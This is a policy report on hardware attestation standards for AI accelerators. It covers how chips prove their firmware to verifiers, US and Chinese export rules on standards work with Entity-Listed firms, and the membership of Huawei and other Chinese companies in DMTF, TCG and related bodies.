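# Chinese chipmakers in the bodies that write attestation standards

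## How a chip proves what it is, and who writes the rules

Attestation is how a computing device proves to a remote party what it is and which firmware it runs. The device signs a report about itself, and a separate party, the verifier, checks it. By the definition in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1*, a successful check establishes that the device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software "without unauthorized modifications". One use is protecting AI models. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a company that releases the key to an encrypted model only after the customer's device has passed such a check.

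Industry groups based largely in the United States write the standards for attestation. Their members include Chinese companies such as Huawei, and some of these companies are on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports of US-controlled goods, software and technology need a licence. Their membership raises the questions of what they may do inside the standards bodies and what they have done there. Huawei also designs accelerators, the chips that train or run AI models, which raises the further questions of whether Chinese and Western accelerators could report on themselves in a common way and what such reports would prove.

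### One accelerator and its report

Before sending anything valuable to an accelerator chip in a rented cloud server, a customer wants to know that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. The customer cannot inspect the chip, and every message to it passes through a host machine that the customer may not trust.

A chip's proof of identity starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives it a unique secret. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes one design, known as DICE, in which the secret is a random value, typically stored in fuses on the chip, that code in read-only memory loads each time the chip starts. The chip derives its signing keys from this secret. The root of trust is the hardware and code that handle the secret first. Nothing runs before them that could check them, so a verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance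 that they work.

As the chip starts, it measures its firmware. A measurement is usually a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the code. The read-only code measures the next stage before handing over control, that stage measures the one after it, and so on. A stage must not be able to rewrite its own record, so the stage below either signs that record or stores it where later code cannot tamper with it. DICE also ties the measurements to the keys. Each layer's identity combines the hardware secret with the layer's measured state, according to the Trusted Computing Group, so modified firmware gets a different identity.

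A dishonest host could still save a good report, load bad firmware and present the old report again. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh, unpredictable random number, and the chip includes it in the report it signs. If a correctly signed report contains that nonce, the chip signed it after the verifier sent the nonce. The nonce does not show when the chip took the measurements, and Birkholz and colleagues note that the values may date from start-up, long before the signature.

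The verifier then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to a trust anchor, the top certificate or public key that it has accepted in advance. If the signature is valid, the verifier compares each measurement with a reference value, the measurement it expects from approved firmware.

Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) offer a working example. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user of the company's developer forum describes the sequence for the Hopper generation. Nvidia's driver passes the nonce and the request to a processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements through a software library for the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). This protocol lets one component authenticate another and read its measurements. The checking software validates the GPU's certificate chain and the signature on the report, then compares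 the measurements of the driver and the card's start-up firmware with reference files. Nvidia hosts these signed "golden" measurements on its own service, according to its *Architecture Overview*. The customer can run the comparison locally or use an Nvidia cloud service that returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields in the result, including whether the nonce matched and whether the runtime measurements matched the reference ones.

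The manufacturer thus supplies much of the evidence about its own product. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that, for its networking devices, the company both vouches for the device and provides the reference values. This arrangement is usual in the industry, and it limits what a good report can prove. The report ties a genuine chip to a particular firmware build but doesn't show that the build is harmless. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that a software hash becomes meaningful only once someone ties it to something like an audit. An opaque hash doesn't help if a government compels a cloud provider to install compromised builds. An attacker who steals the signing keys can also forge reports.

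### What "common" can mean

"Common attestation" can mean a common protocol, a common report format or common trust in whoever signs. Much of the optimism about shared standards comes from treating these three separate achievements as one.

With a common protocol, devices from different makers respond to the same requests in the same sequence of messages, so a host could query a Huawei accelerator and an Nvidia one with the same software. SPDM is the leading candidate. However, a common protocol doesn't necessarily define what the responses mean, and a verifier might need each maker's private documentation to interpret them.

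A common report format would also standardise the report's contents. Birkholz and colleagues observe that what a device signs is often specific to the device and vendor, whereas a verifier's result can be vendor-neutral. They describe two models for the exchange. In the "passport model", the device sends its raw report to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to anyone who asks for it. In the "background-check model", the device gives its raw report to the party that wants assurance, which forwards it to a verifier. In both models, the party making the decision reads only the verifier's result. Chinese and Western chips could therefore send different raw reports and still produce comparable results, provided that a verifier could interpret both and both sides trusted it.

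The last condition is common trust. The IETF architecture describes how a verifier validates a device's signature as "critical to the secure operation" of the system, but does not standardise it. Whoever runs the verifier chooses its trust anchors. Even if a Chinese and an American accelerator used the same protocol and format, an American verifier could reject the Chinese one because it did not accept the manufacturer's certificate, and a Chinese verifier could reject the American one for the same reason.

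### The bodies

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) is a non-profit organisation in Oregon. It began in 2003 with 14 companies, and it says more than 75 now take part in its work groups. It specifies DICE and the older Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and signs measurements.

DMTF, formerly the Distributed Management Task Force, writes standards for managing servers, networks and storage, including SPDM. In February 2026 the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published SPDM as the *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, using text that DMTF prepared.

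PCI-SIG is responsible for PCI Express, a standard link between a host and devices such as accelerators. One of its specifications defines how SPDM applies to these links, according to a Siemens post. PCI-SIG has also specified encryption for the link, and a scheme that lets only an authorised trusted execution environment (a hardware-protected area that shields code and data from the rest of the machine) control a device's functions. Manocha (2025) shows both working with SPDM.

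The IETF, best known for internet protocols, works on the formats for sending attestation reports and results. Its attestation architecture defines roles and vocabulary but no wire protocol.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, supports open-source projects that protect data while a machine is processing it. The consortium has a special interest group on attestation.

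The bodies overlap a good deal. When DMTF announced in 2025 that SPDM would support cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, PCI-SIG and TCG were among five organisations that joined the announcement, according to StorageNewsletter's *Industry Standards Groups Advance Security with SPDM Standard*. Both are DMTF alliance partners, so their representatives can join its working groups but cannot vote.

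### What membership buys

Companies pay for different degrees of influence. The table lists the main corporate membership levels at the Trusted Computing Group, DMTF and the Confidential Computing Consortium.

| Body | Level | Annual dues | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCG | Adopter | $7,500 ($2,500 for firms with fewer than 100 employees) | Comment on specifications; submit products for certification |
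| TCG | Associate | $10,000 | Vote in some work groups |
| TCG | Contributor | $15,000 | Vote in all work groups; see draft specifications; nominate an adviser to the board |
| DMTF | Participation | $8,000 | Vote in working groups; early access to specifications |
| DMTF | Leadership | $14,000 | Vote in committees and board elections; chair groups |
| DMTF | Board | $32,000 | Final vote on releases; set the organisation's direction |
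| Confidential Computing Consortium | General | $5,000–$30,000, by number of employees | Stand for a representative seat on the governing board |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Premier | $60,000 | Voting seats on the governing board and the technical council |

TCG has a further level, Promoter, whose members make up its board together with elected advisers from the Contributor level. To get a seat on DMTF's board, a company has to be a Leadership member and win an election. A Leadership member can also chair the group that drafts a specification and help to elect the board, but the board has the final vote on publication. PCI-SIG had 1,000 member companies at the end of 2024, all on a single tier, and any of them could run for the board, according to insideHPC's *PCI-SIG Reaches 1000 Member Companies Worldwide* (2024). The IETF sells no company memberships, and individuals take part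 in its work directly.

None of this is necessary to use a finished standard. TCG lets anyone download and implement its specifications for free. DMTF lets members and non-members reproduce the text of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2023) with attribution, though it warns that third parties may hold patents on parts of it. PCI-SIG gives members free access to its specifications but charges non-members for everything except a set of code and ID assignments. ISO also sells its edition of SPDM.

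A chipmaker outside DMTF can build SPDM into its products from the public specification, but it gets no vote on the next version and no early access to drafts. Outside TCG, it would also go without certification of its TPMs, which is a member benefit, and the reasonable and non-discriminatory patent terms that members owe one another. A Chinese company expelled from one of these bodies would lose influence but could still use the standard. Membership is also not evidence that a company's chips implement any of the body's standards.

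### Why this matters for AI chips

US export controls on AI chips assume that someone can verify who uses a chip, and for what, after it is sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves don't provide this ability, and several researchers have proposed that chips report on themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects older chips without attestation to leave a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity outside any such scheme for a substantial period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that replacing these chips would take more than a year. Adding the function to existing chips would require finding them first. An international scheme would also have to choose between banning clusters that lack the required hardware and monitoring them more closely, a choice that *International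 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves to the negotiators.

A new Chinese accelerator whose reports no foreign verifier can read, or is willing to trust, would be in much the same position as an old chip that sends no reports. Shared standards could remove part of that obstacle, but they do not yet exist for every component. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) identifies the lack of applicable standards as a frequent bottleneck and gives tamper protection suited to AI chips as its example.

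The evidence on whether Chinese and Western chips could work within one system varies in strength. US export rules determine what a listed company may lawfully receive and contribute in a standards group, but not what it does there. Membership records show which companies have votes, but a company may hold a vote for years without drafting any text. China's acceptance of an international TPM standard is a precedent, although it concerned a different component. The text of a specification shows what a compliant device is able to send, but only products and prototypes show what devices send today. The evidence on whose signatures rival governments would accept is mostly proposals from experts, which can clarify the options but are weak evidence of what any government will agree to.

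## What US export rules allow in standards work with listed firms

An Entity List entry restricts what others may send to a company. It does not stop the company from joining a US standards body, paying dues, voting or proposing text. But a US engineer who explains a draft specification to a colleague from Huawei may be exporting technology to Huawei under US law.

### What a listing forbids

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, apply to technology and software as well as goods. Technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. People can share it in an email, on a slide or in conversation, so a technical meeting can involve an export even if nobody ships anything. Nobody may send a listed company the items named in its entry without a licence. Huawei's entry covered everything subject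 to the regulations. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) noted that the ban applied to companies and individuals wherever they were, and reached US-developed technology shared in international standards bodies.

US export rules do not cover published information, so DMTF needs no licence to let a listed chipmaker use the finished SPDM specification. Drafts are harder to classify, because standards bodies often show them only to members.

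Commerce has added the Chinese chip and server companies that matter most here in several rounds:

| Company | Main products | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend accelerators, servers, telecoms equipment | May 2019 |
| Hygon | Server processors and accelerators | June 2019 |
| Cambricon | AI accelerators | December 2022 |
| Inspur Group | Servers | March 2023 |
| Loongson | Processors | March 2023 |
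| Biren | Graphics processors | October 2023 |
| Moore Threads | Graphics processors | October 2023 |

An entry applies to the legal entities it names. Commerce listed Inspur Group in 2023 but did not add several of its subsidiaries until March 2025. A standards body therefore has to check which company in the group signed the membership agreement to know whether a member is listed.

### From a 5G exception to a general rule

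Commerce listed Huawei on May 16, 2019, and made its first exception for standards work on May 22. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes this history in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, the July 2024 rule that now matters most. The exception was part of a temporary general licence and let US companies take part alongside Huawei in developing 5G standards in a recognised body. Commerce later extended the licence to August 13, 2020. The exception covered only 5G, so it did not help engineers working on server security.

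Several organisations restricted Huawei before the legal position was clear, but the restrictions lasted only days. The Wi-Fi Alliance limited its participation, the SD Association removed Huawei from its membership list, and Huawei itself stepped back from JEDEC, which writes standards for memory chips. All three had restored the relationship by the end of May. The engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing and editing papers, though not from its standards meetings, and lifted the bar in early June after Commerce clarified the rules.

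The uncertainty about what US participants could share lasted much longer. On August 19, 2019, Commerce posted an advisory opinion on which activities were prohibited in standards work involving a listed company. According to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the opinion addressed how the exemption for published information applied to certain releases. Commerce rescinded the opinion ten months later.

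The replacement rule took effect on June 18, 2020. Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security June 18, 2020* (2020) records that Huawei and 114 of its foreign affiliates were on the list by then but still taking part in many standards bodies. The rule let US companies release certain technology to Huawei and these affiliates without a licence if the purpose was "contributing to the revision or development" of a standard in a standards organisation (quoted in International Trade Insights, *BIS Allows U.S. Companies to Work with Huawei on Standards*, 2020). Commerce presented this as help for American companies rather than a concession to Huawei, saying in a statement quoted by International Trade Compliance Update that the listing should not keep US companies out of important standards work "despite Huawei's pervasive participation" in the organisations concerned.

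The 2020 rule applied only to Huawei, so a US engineer had no equivalent permission to discuss an attestation draft with Hygon, which Commerce had listed a year earlier. The rule was also limited to low-level technology and software, and permission for cryptographic technology came only later. This was a serious limitation because attestation protocols consist largely of signatures, hashes and certificates.

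US companies also complained about the definitions of "standard" and "standards organization", which Commerce had taken from a White House budget office circular. Many could not tell whether a particular meeting qualified. The Bureau of Industry and Security later acknowledged that US companies had stopped sharing information in legitimate standards work, partly because listed entities other than Huawei were present. Some standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

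In September 2022, Commerce extended the permission to every company listed under § 744.11, the main section behind the Entity List, and added some cryptographic software and technology. It also made eligibility depend on the activity instead of the organisation, and required an intent to publish the resulting standard.

But since June 2020, Commerce had added more than 400 entities whose entries cited other sections of the regulations, and the 2022 permission did not cover restrictions under those sections. A US participant therefore had to know which companies in a meeting were listed and which legal provision applied to each. Commenters told Commerce that they had to keep rescreening the membership of standards bodies. One predicted that standards organisations would have to separate standards work from their other activities and monitor communications among members.

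The July 2024 rule put qualifying technology and software outside the EAR altogether when someone releases them for a standards-related activity, rather than permitting releases to a particular set of companies. So the recipient's identity no longer matters under the end-user controls in part 744, which include the Entity List and the restrictions on military end users.

### What qualifies

Under the broad 2024 definition, a standard is any document that provides, for common and repeated use, rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes. Standards-related activity includes developing, adopting or applying a standard, and the definition expressly mentions revising, interpreting and implementing one. It also includes conformity assessment, which means checking products against a standard. The Trusted Computing Group's certification of TPMs appears to qualify, which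 matters for any listed company that wants a certificate.

A release must also pass a test of content. The technology or software must belong to one of these classes:

- EAR99, the label for items that are subject to the regulations but do not appear on the Commerce Control List, the department's list of specifically controlled items
- items on that list that Commerce controls only for anti-terrorism reasons
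- certain otherwise controlled encryption software and technology, if the release is specifically for developing, producing or using cryptographic functions.

Most discussion of an attestation standard should fall within these classes, because the order of messages, the layout of a measurement and the way a device signs a nonce reveal little about how to make an advanced chip. The cryptographic provision is useful for SPDM, which can also set up encrypted sessions between components. The rule covers only technology and software, so a US company would still need a licence to send a listed firm a controlled accelerator for an interoperability test.

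The other condition is that the activity must relate to a published standard or be carried out with the intent that the resulting standard will be published. For example, if engineers from Nvidia and Huawei worked out a common attestation report format in a DMTF working group that planned to publish it, their exchanges could qualify. The same exchanges would not qualify if the two companies kept the format to themselves, even if the content were harmless.

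A standard can count as published even if people have to pay for it. Some commenters worried about organisations that release standards only to paying members, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that neither cost nor membership was decisive as long as any interested member of the public could pay the dues and join. This should help PCI-SIG, which charges non-members for most specifications. But if an organisation gave its standards only to members and refused to admit listed Chinese firms, it would have a weaker claim to be publishing them, and so a weaker claim to the exemption for its remaining members. TCG and DMTF avoid this problem by putting their finished specifications online for free.

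Commerce also dropped a phrase that had limited the 2022 definition to standards "with which compliance is not mandatory". Commenters had pointed out that governments sometimes turn voluntary standards into legal requirements. The change could matter for AI chips, because an international agreement or an export rule might later make an attestation standard compulsory. Under the 2024 text, that alone would not disqualify work to maintain the standard.

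### Why Commerce loosened the rule

The Commerce Department concluded that the danger to national security from giving up US leadership in standards "far outweighs the risks" of releasing a limited amount of low-level technology to listed companies. It reasoned that standards work would continue without US companies and that others would write rules to suit their own products. US manufacturers would then have to redesign their products to comply or lose sales.

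One commenter also argued that if standards bodies shut out listed companies, many of them large, those companies may develop competing standards and keep the hardware and software vulnerabilities they discover to themselves. This argument is especially strong for security protocols. A flaw in a protocol such as SPDM could affect devices from every manufacturer that uses it, so all of them would benefit from hearing about it early.

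Commerce had fairly little evidence for the comparison. It received nine relevant comments on its 2022 rule, many from organisations with an obvious interest in looser controls. It relied on their descriptions of a chilling effect rather than on a count of lost proposals or absent engineers. One organisation said that the 2022 rule had already reduced its compliance burden. Still, Commerce's judgement is easier to defend because the exemption limits what can be shared. A listed chipmaker can discuss how its product should communicate with others, but the exemption does not give it access to the controlled designs or manufacturing methods that US policy is meant to deny it.

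### A draft message and a firmware bug

Suppose a US engineer and a Huawei engineer are working on the next version of SPDM. They discuss a proposed message that a host (the requester) would use to request measurements from an accelerator (the responder). The US engineer explains which fields the signature should cover and suggests a change to stop an attacker from replaying an old response.

The 2024 rule covers this conversation because the engineers are developing a standard that DMTF intends to publish, and information about message fields and signatures should pass the content test. A follow-up email would also qualify, because the exemption depends on the purpose of the exchange, not on whether it takes place in an official meeting. But if the US engineer shared confidential circuit designs for an advanced AI chip to explain the proposal, that would probably fall outside the exemption,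 since Commerce controls that kind of technology for reasons other than anti-terrorism.

A month later, the Huawei engineer asks for help with the firmware of an unreleased accelerator, which keeps crashing. The US engineer studies the error logs, finds a fault in how the firmware manages memory and suggests a fix. The exemption does not cover this help, even if the chip uses SPDM, because it is product development with no real connection to developing or applying the standard. If the advice involves technology subject to the EAR, the US engineer needs a licence.

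The answer is less clear if the firmware crashes because it misreads a field in a published SPDM message. The definition includes "interpreting" and "implementing" a standard, and explaining the field to the Huawei engineer looks like both. Huawei need not have released the firmware, because the publication test applies to the standard, not the product.

A commenter had asked Commerce about this kind of situation. The commenter explained that written standards often leave out details that products need in order to work together, so competing vendors test their products against one another at "plugfests". These events usually take place in confidence before the products reach the market, and two vendors exchange only the information they need to find the cause of an incompatibility. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it agreed with most of the comments in this group and made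 clear that work on published standards qualifies, but it did not mention plugfests. A cautious company might therefore let its engineer explain the SPDM field but not debug the rest of the firmware, and it would have good reason to record where the explanation ended and debugging began.

### The position in late 2026

Commerce issued the 2024 text as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately while the department invited further comments. A company that relies on the exemption should therefore check its current wording in § 734.10.

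In September 2025, Commerce extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies in which one or more listed entities hold a combined stake of at least 50 percent, as Cui describes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Under this "affiliates rule", a subsidiary would face the same restrictions as its listed owners even if Commerce had never named it. Commerce suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. It later extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), so the rule is not in force in early December 2026.

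The return of the affiliates rule would make little difference to a qualifying discussion of a draft standard. The rule expands the set of companies that need a licence to receive items subject to the EAR, whereas the 2024 exemption takes the technology out of the EAR whoever receives it. The rule would affect the activities around the standards work. A US company that now gives private engineering help to an unlisted subsidiary of a Chinese group might need a licence to continue, and it would have to investigate the subsidiary's ownership to find out.

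### China's own controls

US rules govern what Chinese companies receive from US participants, while Chinese law, which may soon become stricter, governs what those companies contribute. According to Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*, China bans the export of some technologies in its catalogue of controlled technologies and requires a licence for the others, while companies can generally export unlisted technologies freely. On October 16, 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until November 15.

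The draft would restrict exports of design technology for AI chips with 2.5-dimensional or 3-dimensional structures, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). These chips place several pieces of silicon side by side or stack them in one package. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) describes the threshold as fairly low, with manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below among the criteria. The accelerator makers Cambricon and HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, would no longer be free to transfer their underlying designs abroad, though they could still sell finished chips. The draft also covers high-speed links and other technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards.

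China's commerce ministry plans to automatically license AI technology exports that serve certain purposes, including taking part in setting international standards, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry says companies could essentially export as soon as they file. Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt altogether.

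An ordinary contribution to SPDM is therefore unlikely to cause export-control problems. A proposal for a new message need not disclose how an accelerator works inside, and a Chinese company could probably use the automatic licensing procedure if it did reveal some controlled technology. Contributions that describe the root of trust in detail carry the greatest risk, since explaining how a chip protects its first secret could reveal part of its design. Unlike the US exemption, which removes qualifying exchanges from export control, an automatic Chinese licence still requires the company to tell the government what it is sending.

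From the announcement until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register some exports of the listed technologies before making them. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences to use Chinese technology abroad and changes that put the technology under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Merely presenting a proposal at a meeting is not on this list, but a patent licence might be. TCG members must license patents to one another on reasonable terms, so a Chinese member whose contribution relied on a patent for a listed technology could have to register the resulting licence.

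Early experience suggests that registration is not a de facto ban. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. This is weak evidence of how officials would treat a chipmaker that wanted to share design details with a US-based working group, because both companies develop AI models and the source has an interest in presenting the policy as open.

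### Permission and practice

Companies may choose not to use an exemption, and their lawyers often have good reasons to be more cautious than the law requires. Before the 2024 rule, one organisation told the Commerce Department that it expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that listed companies might attend unless Commerce widened the exemption. Commerce did so, but it is hard to tell from official records whether those lawyers changed their minds, because companies do not need a licence for technology releases that fall outside the EAR. Evidence that US and Chinese engineers are using the exemption has to come from the standards bodies' membership lists, meeting records and the names on their specifications.

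## Where Chinese firms sit, and what they have contributed

Since Commerce began listing Chinese companies, they have stayed in the bodies that write attestation standards, and several vote alongside Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Most of these companies make servers. Specialist makers of AI accelerators, such as Cambricon and Biren, are largely missing. Huawei has positions in more of these bodies than any other Chinese company, but the only Chinese companies credited in SPDM are Alibaba and Lenovo.

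The table gives each company's most recent dated position. A dash in the last column means no confirmed listing of the company itself, though Commerce may have listed a subsidiary.

| Company | Body | Tier or role | Date of record | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | DMTF | Leadership (second tier) | March 2026 | May 2019 |
| Huawei | Confidential Computing Consortium | Premier; seats on the governing board and technical council | June 2026 | May 2019 |
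| Huawei | GlobalPlatform | Full member through a subsidiary; chairs the China task force | August 2026 | May 2019 |
| Huawei | TCG | Probably a member; board seat unconfirmed | October 2026 | May 2019 |
| Lenovo | DMTF | Board | March 2026 | – |
| Alibaba | DMTF | Leadership | March 2026 | – |
| H3C | DMTF | Leadership | March 2026 | – |
| IEIT Systems (formerly Inspur) | DMTF | Leadership | March 2026 | Inspur Group March 2023, several subsidiaries March 2025 |
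| xFusion | DMTF | Leadership | March 2026 | – |
| Loongson | DMTF | Participation (third tier) | March 2026 | March 2023 |
| Montage | DMTF | Participation | March 2026 | – |
| Hygon | DMTF | Absent | March 2026 | June 2019 |
| Cambricon | DMTF | Absent | March 2026 | December 2022 |
| Biren, Moore Threads | DMTF | Absent | March 2026 | October 2023 |

### Server makers at DMTF

DMTF matters most for accelerators because it writes SPDM. In March 2026, at least eight of the 64 companies in DMTF's three voting tiers were Chinese. Lenovo was one of eight companies on the board. The 21 Leadership members included Huawei, Alibaba, H3C, IEIT Systems and xFusion, a server maker that began as part of Huawei. The processor designer Loongson and the memory chip maker Montage were at the Participation level.

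Nvidia and AMD were Leadership members too. Huawei therefore formally has the same rights as Nvidia in the group that drafts SPDM, and more rights in the wider organisation than Arm, Meta or Qualcomm, which were a tier below. But a company's tier is a poor guide to its interest in attestation. The Brazilian computer maker Positivo has a board seat, and so a final vote on each version of SPDM, while Nvidia, which uses SPDM in its GPUs, has no such vote.

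DMTF also runs two industry forums, and their membership gives a better idea of why the Chinese companies joined DMTF. IEIT Systems and Lenovo are among the 14 promoters of the forum for Redfish, DMTF's standard for managing servers remotely, and Alibaba, H3C and Huawei are supporters. Loongson and Lenovo belong to the other forum, which covers an older management standard. Server makers need these standards so that data centres can manage their machines with existing software. SPDM has no equivalent forum, so the public lists do not show which companies send engineers to the security work.

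Three Chinese organisations are non-voting alliance partners of DMTF: the China Communications Standards Association, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the Open Data Center Committee, an industry group. The US-based Open Compute Project, which publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, has the same status. A Chinese chipmaker outside DMTF might hear about a draft through one of the Chinese partners, although there is no direct evidence that this happens.

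### The missing accelerator specialists

Huawei and Loongson are members of DMTF even though they are on the Entity List. Cambricon, Hygon, Biren and Moore Threads are also on the list but have not joined, so being listed alone does not explain their absence. The 2024 export rule lets US engineers discuss draft standards with all six companies on the same terms.

Three American AI chip specialists, Cerebras, Groq and Tenstorrent, did not appear among DMTF's members in March 2026 either. The members that design accelerators tend to have another large business in processors, servers or cloud computing, as AMD, Intel, Google, Huawei and Alibaba do. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, designs accelerators for Alibaba's data centres.

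A more likely explanation is the division of labour in the industry. A specialist sells a card or module that another company installs in a server. The server maker has to get components from many suppliers to work with one management system, so it has a strong interest in how they communicate. The specialist can wait for the finished specification and implement whatever its customers require.

Chinese server makers may therefore influence accelerators that they do not design. If IEIT Systems or H3C required SPDM in the accelerators they buy, Cambricon would have a commercial reason to support it, even if it never attended a standards meeting. Without that requirement, Cambricon might see little point in the expense.

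PCI-SIG is a more natural body for these specialists to join, since many accelerators connect to their hosts through PCI Express. But its membership is so broad that joining shows little more than that a company makes, or plans to make, a product that uses PCI Express.

### A board seat lost before the sanctions

Huawei used to have a seat on DMTF's board. DMTF announced Huawei's election on April 4, 2011, which brought the board to 14 companies. Jeffrey Wheeler, Huawei's technical leader for cloud management, represented the company and said it would share its expertise in telecommunications. DMTF did not publish SPDM until eight years later, so the seat gave Huawei no say over the protocol.

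Huawei had left DMTF's board by May 11, 2015, when DMTF announced Lenovo's election and named the 13 companies Lenovo was joining, which did not include Huawei. The exact date is unclear, but Huawei left at least four years before Commerce listed it, so the listing cannot have been the cause.

The departure also looks like ordinary turnover. AMD, Citrix, EMC, Fujitsu, IBM and Oracle left the board over the same period, so half of the 2011 members were gone by 2015. AMD and IBM are now Leadership members, like Huawei. The listing could still make it harder for Huawei to return to the board, because it would need votes from other Leadership members, many of them American companies with government customers. It is unknown whether Huawei has tried to return.

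### Huawei at the Trusted Computing Group

Huawei joined TCG's board in May 2016 (Trusted Computing Group, 2016) and stayed on it after the listing. Lenovo was already on the board, so two of its 12 companies were Chinese. Kai Chen, a Huawei employee, had co-chaired TCG's Greater China forum until 2015, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Dr. Kai Chen*. Taobao China Software, an Alibaba subsidiary, also joined TCG in 2016.

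Silviu Vlasceanu, who led research on trusted computing at Huawei, served on TCG's board and technical committee. According to a biography in his October 2023 presentation, *TCG Standards for Zero-Trust*, he had done so for the previous seven years. That period includes May 2019, when the Wi-Fi Alliance and other organisations briefly restricted Huawei, so TCG apparently kept Huawei's representative on its board throughout.

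Vlasceanu also co-chaired TCG's work group on cyber-resilient technologies. TCG announced the work group in 2019 to develop ways for a device to protect its firmware, detect corruption and return to a known good state. In 2022 it published requirements for the hardware building blocks, such as a watchdog timer that can force a device to reset and start recovery.

This is the clearest example of Huawei helping to lead technical work in one of these bodies. The work is close to attestation, because a device has to detect that its firmware is wrong before it can report or repair the problem. But the group mainly works on recovery, not the format of a report to an outside verifier. Vlasceanu's biography describes Huawei's use of TCG technologies in routers, server processors, base stations and the small controllers that manage servers, but does not mention accelerators.

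A 2022 agreement between TCG and DMTF connects Huawei to SPDM more directly. Under the agreement, TCG would provide security expertise to the DMTF group responsible for the protocol (DMTF, 2022). The agreement names contacts for seven TCG groups. The four contacts for the cyber-resilient technologies group were from Microsoft, Dell, HP and Huawei, whose contact was Vlasceanu.

Three years after the listing, three large US companies were willing to share a formal liaison role with Huawei. This is useful evidence of what happened in practice, but weaker evidence that Huawei shaped SPDM, because the contacts for TCG's DICE and attestation groups, whose subjects are closest to the protocol, worked for Microsoft, Intel and Germany's Fraunhofer institute. The two organisations also said they did not intend to exchange confidential information and that their meetings would cover public information.

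It is unclear whether Huawei still has its seat on the board of the Trusted Computing Group (TCG). In early December 2026, the group's website gave the number of directors as 11, but the available text does not identify their employers. The best recent evidence of membership is a list of security contacts that TCG updated on October 15, 2026. The list describes the contacts as the response teams of member companies and includes Huawei and Lenovo. Such lists can go out of date, and a company does not need a board seat to appear on one.

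Nvidia's role is better documented. In February 2024, Trusted Computing Group appointed Joe Pennisi, a principal security architect at Nvidia, president and chairman. He was still president in May 2025, when the group added Arm to its board. Pennisi had previously been a board member and treasurer, so he and Vlasceanu probably served together. Before moving to Nvidia, he founded the product security organisation for Lenovo's PC business.

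Careers like this make it risky to treat an engineer's employer as a sign of fixed national allegiance. Names and job titles call for the same caution. According to the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), Fan Zhang became a co-chair of its Greater China forum in November 2019. Zhang was based in China but worked for Intel.

### Sharing a board with Nvidia

The most recent evidence of Huawei and Nvidia working in the same leadership bodies comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium. As of June 1, 2026, the consortium's *Governing Board* listed ten people on the board and five on the technical advisory council. Huawei had one person on each, with Yier Jin, its chief scientist for trusted computing, on the board and Zhipeng Huang, who directs open-source work for its computing products, on the council. TikTok, the video app created by China's ByteDance, had Mingshen Sun on both.

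Nvidia had more influence than Huawei. One of its employees was vice-chair of the board, and two sat on the technical council, one of them as chair. Google chaired the board, which also included AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Meta. Huawei's voting seats come with its paid Premier membership, so they do not show that other members elected it or valued its work.

The council's responsibilities extend to SPDM because the Confidential Computing Consortium hosts an SPDM software project. The consortium reported that the project reached a milestone in June 2026 involving post-quantum cryptography and FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. That month, the council also moved another project, Keystone, to emeritus status. Huawei therefore had a seat on the committee that oversees an SPDM implementation, though this does not mean it wrote any of the code. The council's membership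 may have changed since June.

Other Chinese members appear more as users of confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025) describes an AI service that the phone maker OPPO developed with Intel and Alibaba and demonstrated at Alibaba's conference in Hangzhou. The service protects data with a trusted execution environment built into Intel processors, so its hardware root of trust is American.

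### GlobalPlatform's China task force

GlobalPlatform writes specifications for secure chips and trusted execution environments, mainly for products such as phones and payment cards. Huawei's Yi Qiang chairs its China task force, according to GlobalPlatform's *Annual Report 2026* (2026). When GlobalPlatform set up the task force in 2016, a Huawei employee was one of several vice-chairs, according to Global Security Mag's *GlobalPlatform Launches China Task Force*. The first chair came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute.

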